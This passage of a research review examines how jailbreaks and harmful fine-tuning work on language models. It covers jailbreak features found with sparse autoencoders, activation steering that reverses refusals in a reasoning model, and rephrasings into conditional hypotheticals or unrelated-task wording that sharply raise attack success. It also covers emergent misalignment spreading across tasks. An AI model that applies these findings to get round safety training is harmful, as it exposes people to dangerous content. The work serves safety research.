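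The researchers first checked this on a 25-million-parameter model that they trained from scratch on clean children's stories, so they knew which inputs would be unfamiliar to it. They then gave it stories with typing errors. As the share of misspelled words rose from 0 to 100%, the number of active features grew by nearly 30%.

The researchers then sorted 9,938 jailbreak prompts by whether Llama had complied. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. That difference is partly a result of choosing features for their correlation with success. Successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall, which is better evidence.

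Suresh and colleagues then trained the model so that the features of successful jailbreaks moved towards those of failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped by only 0.09 percentage points, and the model did not refuse more harmless requests. The features, or something closely tied to them, therefore affect whether a jailbreak succeeds.

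A jailbreak input can be both "unfamiliar" and "safe-looking". The study compares successful jailbreaks with failed ones and deliberately leaves out benign prompts. In the testbed's terms, ΔW responds to a few input directions. An attacked input can be unusual in hundreds of other ways and still have almost no component along those few, so the update affects it much as it would a safe input. This reading also fits the earlier argument that all three testbed jailbreaks exploit gaps in the safety data. Training a sparse autoencoder on the testbed model would test this reading directly, since the researcher knows which inputs safety fine-tuning covered.

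Jailbreaks can also work through attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that some optimised suffixes work by dominating the information that attention carries to the last positions before the answer. The testbed's analysis of MLP layers would not detect this mechanism.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, and the text they write becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, examined how this affects refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses and pushed its activations away from refusal, with different treatments of the reasoning:

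| Activations | Reasoning | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Written anew under the push | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from the 94% condition | 48% |

The intervention worked much better without the original reasoning, so that reasoning evidently protects the refusal. Reasoning can also undermine refusal. In the last row, reasoning written under the intervention reversed almost half of the refusals after the researchers had stopped changing the activations. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the model's internal state and the text it writes, and measuring only one would miss much of the mechanism.

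The evidence comes from one model, and Yang and colleagues did not establish which parts of the reasoning mattered. They noticed that the original reasoning tended to include ethical objections that were missing from the altered reasoning, but they did not check this in all samples or test the effect of removing the objections.

Training a model to reason can also weaken its refusals. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) found that two models DeepSeek had trained on long chains of reasoning gave harmful answers 29% to 45% of the time, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Simple reminders in the prompt lowered these rates, as did removing neurons that were important for reasoning but not for safety. Removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference.

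Li, Si and colleagues infer that reasoning training masked the safety mechanisms without deleting them. This resembles the wrapper in the 2023 study of fine-tuning, except that here the hidden ability is refusal.

### Where the testbed and current models part ways

The testbed reduces a refusal to a single repeated token, while newer models often give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a safe but limited one, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1.

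Suppose a question has both legitimate and dangerous uses. A detailed answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, giving 0.2, and a general overview might score 0.7 and 1, giving 0.7. Training therefore favours the overview. A clearly dangerous answer gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is.

Several results may depend on the null token, so this gap makes them less certain. Sensitivity on unsafe inputs might not fall if the model tailored each limited answer to the question. For the same reason, the unsafe cluster might not have its stretched shape. The left null space may also matter less, because a partial answer draws on existing skills, whereas a null token requires a new output.

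Output-focused training also means that an attack may fail even when its input looks safe. In the testbed, the instruction alone determines whether the model should refuse. Yuan and colleagues instead reward models according to the content of the response, so a disguised request can still lead to a penalty if the answer is dangerous. The testbed could represent this with a partial answer. Given the mixed instruction "F H" and the text "p s r p", where F is forbidden and H swaps r and s, the model would apply only H and output "p r s p". The correct response to the attack JB-CO-Task would then be neither a refusal nor a full answer.

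The testbed also omits conversation. Each input contains one instruction, whereas chatbot users can spread a request over many messages, each harmless when read alone. The testbed's success rates don't measure such attacks. Its explanation may also fail for conversations, because it locates the decision at the position just before the first answer token, and a conversation contains many such positions. The network accepts at most 100 tokens, and a complete sample with markers takes 36 to 56. Two short exchanges would therefore fit, but a realistic conversation would require a longer input and new training data.

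The testbed model does not reason before it answers, which casts doubt on the claim that late MLP layers trigger the refusal. It computes its answer in a single pass, so its decision can be changed internally only through its weights or activations. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a reasoning model can partly rebuild a refusal from its own text after someone has disturbed its activations. Scaling ΔW up or down might therefore have a much weaker or less predictable effect in such a model. Letting the testbed model write the result of the first relabelling before the second would be a modest step towards reasoning, and would give it a chance to change its decision halfway.

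Safety fine-tuning is also the last stage of training in the testbed, but developers and users often train a model further for reasoning, medicine or some other purpose. The reported success rates and weight geometry describe a model immediately after safety fine-tuning, and both could change with further training. Adding a later training stage to the 2024 design would therefore be more useful than another comparison of safety methods.

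Finally, the Llama models are more than 2,000 times as large as the testbed model, and their residual streams have 4,096 dimensions, compared with 192 in the testbed. This difference matters most for the conclusion that one compact update accounts for refusal. A larger network has more room for the independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, and an attack that evades one of them may still trigger another. Training networks of several sizes on the same artificial language would show whether the number of these directions grows with size. Most of the real models in these studies have fewer than ten billion parameters, so a finding that holds in both the testbed and Llama may still fail in the largest commercial systems, whose weights outside researchers cannot examine.

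## Pairing a synthetic experiment with one in natural language

The Llama checks tested for effects seen in the testbed, such as separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs, but did not recreate their causes. A stricter strategy is to vary one suspected cause in controlled data while holding everything else fixed, and then look for the same effect in natural language.

Synthetic and natural-language experiments have opposite weaknesses, which *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes in terms borrowed from the social sciences. An experiment has internal validity if the researcher's change caused the effect, external validity if the effect also holds for the models the researcher cares about, and construct validity if the change and the measurement match the question. Synthetic experiments tend to be strong on internal validity and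 weak on the other two. König and colleagues point out that more experiments on small models cannot fix this, because only a test on the larger model can show whether a result carries over. They recommend pursuing several strategies in parallel where possible.

Research on how models learn grammar faces the same trade-off. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) notes that natural languages differ in vocabulary and in the source and amount of available text, so comparing them rarely isolates one grammatical property. A synthetic language removes those differences, but the researcher usually sets how often each word and construction occurs, and it is hard to match the frequencies found in real text.

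### Sentence patterns and topics

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, suspected that language models use a sentence's grammatical pattern as a shortcut to its topic. They define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in the training data. If most geography questions share one pattern, a model can learn to give a geographical answer to any text with that pattern. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

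For the synthetic half, the researchers took pairs of names from a database of Wikipedia facts, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. They gave each type of fact a single sentence pattern. In the pattern for countries, the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. The wording is deliberately vague because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal the topic. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples and tested whether the models could supply the second name.

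The main test put a pair into the sentence for a different type of fact. For example, a place and its country went into the sentence for genres. Accuracy fell from 91–94% to 35–51%, an average drop of 51 points across six models (a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of three sizes).

They also reworded the sentences in four ways. These are the results for the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model:

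| Wording | Same pattern as in training? | Accuracy with the pair's own sentence | Accuracy with another type's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | yes | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | yes | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | yes | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | yes | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | no | 84% | 50% |

The models clearly learned to use the sentence as a cue to the type of fact, but it is less clear that they relied on its grammatical pattern. Random words that kept the pattern lowered this model's score by 81 points, while a paraphrase that broke the pattern but kept the meaning lowered it by only 10. Each pattern came with its own vocabulary in training, so either the pattern or the vocabulary could have been the cue. Filling every pattern with many unrelated sets of words would separate the two.

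Shaib and colleagues also conclude that syntax can override meaning, partly because accuracy stayed high with antonyms. But their printed antonym version of the country sentence replaces "have" with "lack" and "association" with "detachment". The two reversals cancel, so the sentence still means roughly that the place and the country belong together. The wording is also so vague that someone who reads that Ontario "has an association with" something cannot tell whether to name Canada or Toronto. In this dataset, the form of the sentence is the only clue to which answer the researchers want, so a model that relies on it is not ignoring a meaning that favors a different answer.

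For the natural-language experiment, the researchers needed a method that works on models they had not trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of instruction data built by inserting examples into a fixed set of templates, and tried each example with every template. For each example, they treated the templates with which the model answered correctly as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. They then reworded all the templates as in the table and looked for a large accuracy gap between the two groups, together with high accuracy on familiar templates even when the rewording destroyed the meaning.

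With synonyms, OLMo-2 7B classified tweet sentiment correctly 85% of the time on familiar templates and 48% of the time on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%.

However, the method of sorting the templates could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 combinations right, and rewording them changes some results at random, so that it now gets 48 of those 60 right and 12 of the other 40. The total is still 60, but accuracy is 80% on the "familiar" combinations and 30% on the others, although topic plays no part. The second sign would rule this out, but OLMo-2 does not show it, scoring 46% on antonyms and 15% on random words. The samples may also be small. Every score for GPT-4o-mini on this task is a multiple of one eighth or one ninth, which would fit groups of eight and nine prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative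 because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2.

In their last experiment, on refusals, they combined 1,000 harmful requests with wording typical of a task for which the training data contained no refusals. The most effective arrangement lowered OLMo-2 7B Instruct's refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. For OpenAI's models, the main text gives one worked example, in which GPT-4o-mini complied, although the abstract names GPT-4o.

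The effect is large, but the controls again suggest that it comes more from the words than the syntax. When the researchers replaced the added words with synonyms and kept the pattern, the refusal rate was 35.7%, barely below the starting rate. Wording from maths tasks, which presumably also call for few refusals, raised the refusal rate in eight of ten conditions. The experiment therefore shows that text from an unrelated task can weaken refusals, but not that the grammatical pattern is responsible.

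### Grammatical mood and refusal

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, studied a similar cause in natural language. Grammatical mood is the difference between a command ("Design a bicycle"), a question ("How do people design bicycles?") and a statement. The researchers put 100 harmful requests, and 100 harmless ones that sound alarming, into eight forms each, varying the mood, tense and voice. They gave these to 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten attempts produced a harmful answer.

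Every model was at or near its safest when requests were phrased as commands, and weakest when they were phrased as conditional hypotheticals. The attack success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the hypotheticals than for the commands. Allowing ten attempts widens the gap. For Gemma 2 2B, which the researchers examined separately, the gap was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 points with a single answer generated by always choosing the most probable token.

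The models' internal activations still seem to have distinguished the rephrased harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier trained on the activations for requests phrased as commands separated harmful from harmless requests with about 70% accuracy, and did about equally well on the other forms. That accuracy is far from perfect, but the harmless requests were hard to tell from the harmful ones. This differs from the testbed explanation, in which attacked inputs resemble safe ones.

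#### A causal test on one feature

To find out what did go wrong, Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. They searched the early layers for features that would increase the later refusal signal if strengthened, and whose activity differed between commands and conditional sentences in a separate collection of text. The feature they studied most closely responds to "imperative forms of verbs", according to its automatically generated label.

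They then changed the strength of this feature without changing the prompt:

| Prompts | Change to the feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, not commands, previously answered | strengthened | 100% refused |
| Harmless lookalikes, not commands, previously answered | strengthened | 49% to 66% refused, depending on the form |
| Harmful commands, previously refused | weakened | 23% answered, 8% with harmful content |

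Strengthening three random features by the same amount produced refusals on 18% of the harmful prompts. Strengthening similar features found in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B led to refusals in 97% and 98% of cases. The researchers describe refusal as a soft "and" condition, where harmful content and the form of a command both push the model towards refusing.

The comparison with random features makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers chose both the imperative feature and its strength to raise the refusal signal, but did not select the random features this way. A fairer control would use features that raise the refusal signal just as much but do not respond to grammatical mood. The model also refused harmless lookalikes, so the feature may push it towards refusal in general. Weakening the feature is a better test of whether refusal normally depends on it, and doing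 so had only a modest effect.

#### Changing the safety data

The retraining experiment provides stronger evidence about the cause. In the instruction and preference data for three families of open models, commands made up 59% to 87% of the English user prompts that the researchers classified as commands or questions. To test whether this imbalance matters, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of a dataset. One had no safety examples, one had safety examples phrased as commands, and one had safety examples in varied forms. They kept the safety examples to about 1% of the data. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts:

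| Form of the test request | No safety data | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase in place of a verb | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, passive voice | 76% | 49% | 13% |

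Safety examples phrased as commands gave complete protection against commands and almost none against conditional requests. Varied examples reduced the average over the eight forms from 41% to 11.5%, with little change in general ability. The worst case fell from 85%, for conditional requests, to 23%, for commands, which became the weakest form after retraining. The researchers say the worst case fell from 85% to 8%, but both of those figures are for conditional requests.

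Klerings and colleagues suggest that responses to commands became less safe because the varied dataset had fewer safety examples phrased as commands, while most of its ordinary instructions were still commands. Adding varied examples without removing any commands would test this. They do not present their dataset as a general remedy, since any dataset will have some other bias.

The study has no synthetic experiment, but it pairs well with JB-MisGen, the testbed attack that gives a forbidden task a second name. In both cases, the model understands a form of request that is missing from its safety data, which is the condition for mismatched generalization. Klerings and colleagues also added the missing form to the safety data, and the attack rate fell.

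The corresponding step in the testbed would be to include the second names in safety fine-tuning. By keeping the total number of refusal examples fixed, the researcher could also test whether covering more names weakens refusal for the original ones, as it seems to have done for commands. Varying the number of examples per name would then show how many each name needs. The result would help explain the rise from 0% to 23%.

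### Harmful fine-tuning across tasks and topics

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, designed a synthetic and a natural-language dataset on the same plan. They study harmful fine-tuning rather than jailbreaks, so their experiments change the model by training it on bad answers and don't use disguised requests.

Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that when training and test prompts already produce overlapping activations, fine-tuning shifts those activations in more similar ways. Askin and colleagues asked whether it matters more that prompts share a domain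 (the topic) or a task (what the model must do with the prompt).

#### Steps, walks and answers

The basic units of their artificial language are hidden "steps", each representing an idea, such as a symptom in a medical question. Each step has its own small context-free grammar, which generates the two to five tokens that express it. The same idea can therefore appear in any wording its grammar allows. In the 2024 testbed, by contrast, one grammar generates the whole text.

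A domain consists of 16 steps and a map that gives the probability of moving from one step to another. To write a prompt, a program takes a random walk of three to six steps on this map, writes out each step with its grammar, and puts a task label in front. The model receives only the tokens. The design resembles the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues, with a small grammar at each state.

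The task determines which steps form the answer. In the paper's example, the walk visits steps 4, 25 and 46, and the answer is step 4. The program writes the answer as a new sample from that step's grammar, so the model cannot rely on copying tokens and has to recognise the step. A short ending specific to the task follows the answer.

Each task has two variants. In the "first or last" task, variant 1 is the last step of the walk and variant 2 is the first, so the answers for this walk would be step 46 and step 4. In other tasks, the variants are the most and least frequent steps, or the two outer steps and the middle one. Askin and colleagues call variant 1 aligned and variant 2 misaligned only because the model learned to prefer variant 1 before the harmful fine-tuning. Neither variant is intrinsically harmful or wrong. The language has no refusals, so experiments with it cannot show how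 a model comes to decline a request.

The researchers trained a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 in three stages:

1. Pre-training lasted 15,000 steps and included both variants of every task.
2. Alignment training lasted 3,000 steps and used only variant 1, in every combination of domain and task.
3. Harmful fine-tuning lasted 8 or 10 steps, with 16 examples each, and used only variant 2 in a single combination.

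They then measured how much more often the model gave variant 2 in all the combinations.

#### Results in the artificial language

The smaller of their two artificial worlds has five domains and six tasks. In one experiment, the harmful fine-tuning used a task that asks for the first step that occurs only once (variant 1) or the first that occurs repeatedly (variant 2). The ranges cover all five domains:

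| Task in the test | Increase in variant 2 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unrepeated or repeated step (the fine-tuned task) | 84 to 93 |
| Most or least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| First or last step | 28 to 39 |
| Second or second-to-last step, and outer or middle steps | 11 to 21 |
| Majority or minority step | about 0 |

The increase on the fine-tuned task varied little across domains, and was just as large in one whose map had almost nothing in common with the training domain's. Changing the task made a great difference, and tasks with related rules were affected most.

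In the larger world, the similarity of domains and tasks varies by degrees. Misalignment spread further when either was more similar, but task similarity had the stronger effect. In another experiment in this world, misalignment on the fine-tuned task rose by 21 to 37 points even in two domains left out of all three training stages.

Part of this result, the spread across domains, follows from the design. Variant 2 of "first or last" is the same rule in every domain, so a model that has learned one rule per task will carry a change in that rule from one domain to the next. The spread to other tasks is more informative, because variant 2 of another task is a different rule and the researchers did not program any link between, say, repeated steps and infrequent ones.

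#### Results in natural language

The natural-language dataset combines three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). For each of the 12 combinations, the researchers generated 4,100 training prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. They fine-tuned open chat models on the bad answers from one combination and tested them on all 12. An AI judge scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In a check on 400 responses, the judge agreed with a human on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the task.

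The main pattern was the same as in the artificial language. Misalignment was typically strongest on the task the model had been fine-tuned on, and varied less between domains than between tasks. This held for Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The researchers also tested the models on 240 prompts from 29 domains, so the result does not depend only on the three original topics.

The task used for the bad answers also affected the overall rate of misalignment. Averaged over all test combinations, the fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B models gave misaligned responses 24% of the time after training on summarisation and 63% after training on tutoring. The averages for the three training domains were all between 45% and 48%.

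There are two reasons for caution. A request for a summary leaves less room for a coherent but harmful response than a request for advice, so the tasks may differ for reasons unrelated to similarity. Distances between tasks and distances between domains also have no common scale. A model may represent medicine and finance as closer to each other than advice and summarisation.

In one result from a related experiment, however, the shared domain mattered more than the shared task. A Qwen3-14B model that learned from the outputs of another model misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned responses to 75% of requests for medical advice but only 45% of requests for finance tutoring. This is probably because advice and tutoring are similar tasks, since both can involve telling the user what to do. Misalignment also spread easily between them in the main experiments, much as it did between the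 two frequency-based tasks in the artificial language.

### What counts as a match

When both experiments in a pair give the same result, the synthetic one shows that the cause can produce the effect when nothing else changes, and the natural-language one shows that the effect also occurs in ordinary language. This works only if both experiments vary the same thing and measure the same kind of outcome. Askin and colleagues come closest, because in both settings they fine-tuned on one combination of domain and task and tested the others. Shaib and colleagues' synthetic experiment does little to explain their refusal experiment, because the first measures recall of facts after special training, while the second adds text to the prompts of an already trained model.

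Matching behaviour can still come from different mechanisms. Askin and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism by changing activations along a single direction. In the smaller artificial world, adding the direction to the aligned model reduced variant 1 answers from 96% to 23%, but subtracting it from the misaligned model raised them only from 55% to 64%. They report the same steering pattern in natural language. This makes a common mechanism more plausible but is not strong evidence for one, because many language model behaviours respond to steering along a single direction.

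A natural-language experiment tests a synthetic result only if its outcome could contradict that result. Askin and colleagues' results would not have matched if models trained on bad medical advice had generally become worse at medical summaries than at financial advice. The explanation that grammatical mood matters because of missing safety data would have failed if conditional requests had remained just as effective after the safety data covered them. Shaib and colleagues' refusal experiment does not match their claim about syntax, because swapping in synonyms while keeping the syntactic pattern barely weakened refusals.

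Research on in-context learning provides an older example of a failed match. Several groups had shown, using hand-constructed weights or models trained specifically to learn from examples, that a transformer can process the examples in its prompt in a way equivalent to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) looked for the same equivalence in LLaMA-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's predictions changed with the order. The hand-constructed versions also required some weight matrices to be almost entirely zeros, and LLaMA's are not. The original results still prove that a transformer can behave this way, but they don't establish that a language model trained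 on ordinary text does.

A synthetic result that hasn't been tested in natural language is different from one that was tested and failed to hold. Askin and colleagues found that a larger share of variant 2 in pre-training made misalignment on a difficult task spread further. When the share rose from 32.5% to 100%, the average rate of variant 2 outside the fine-tuned combination rose from about 7% to 15%. On an easy task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%. Testing this in natural language would mean pre-training several large models on different data, which the researchers considered too expensive. For now, the finding is a prediction about large models, and a developer that already trains several versions of a model could test it.
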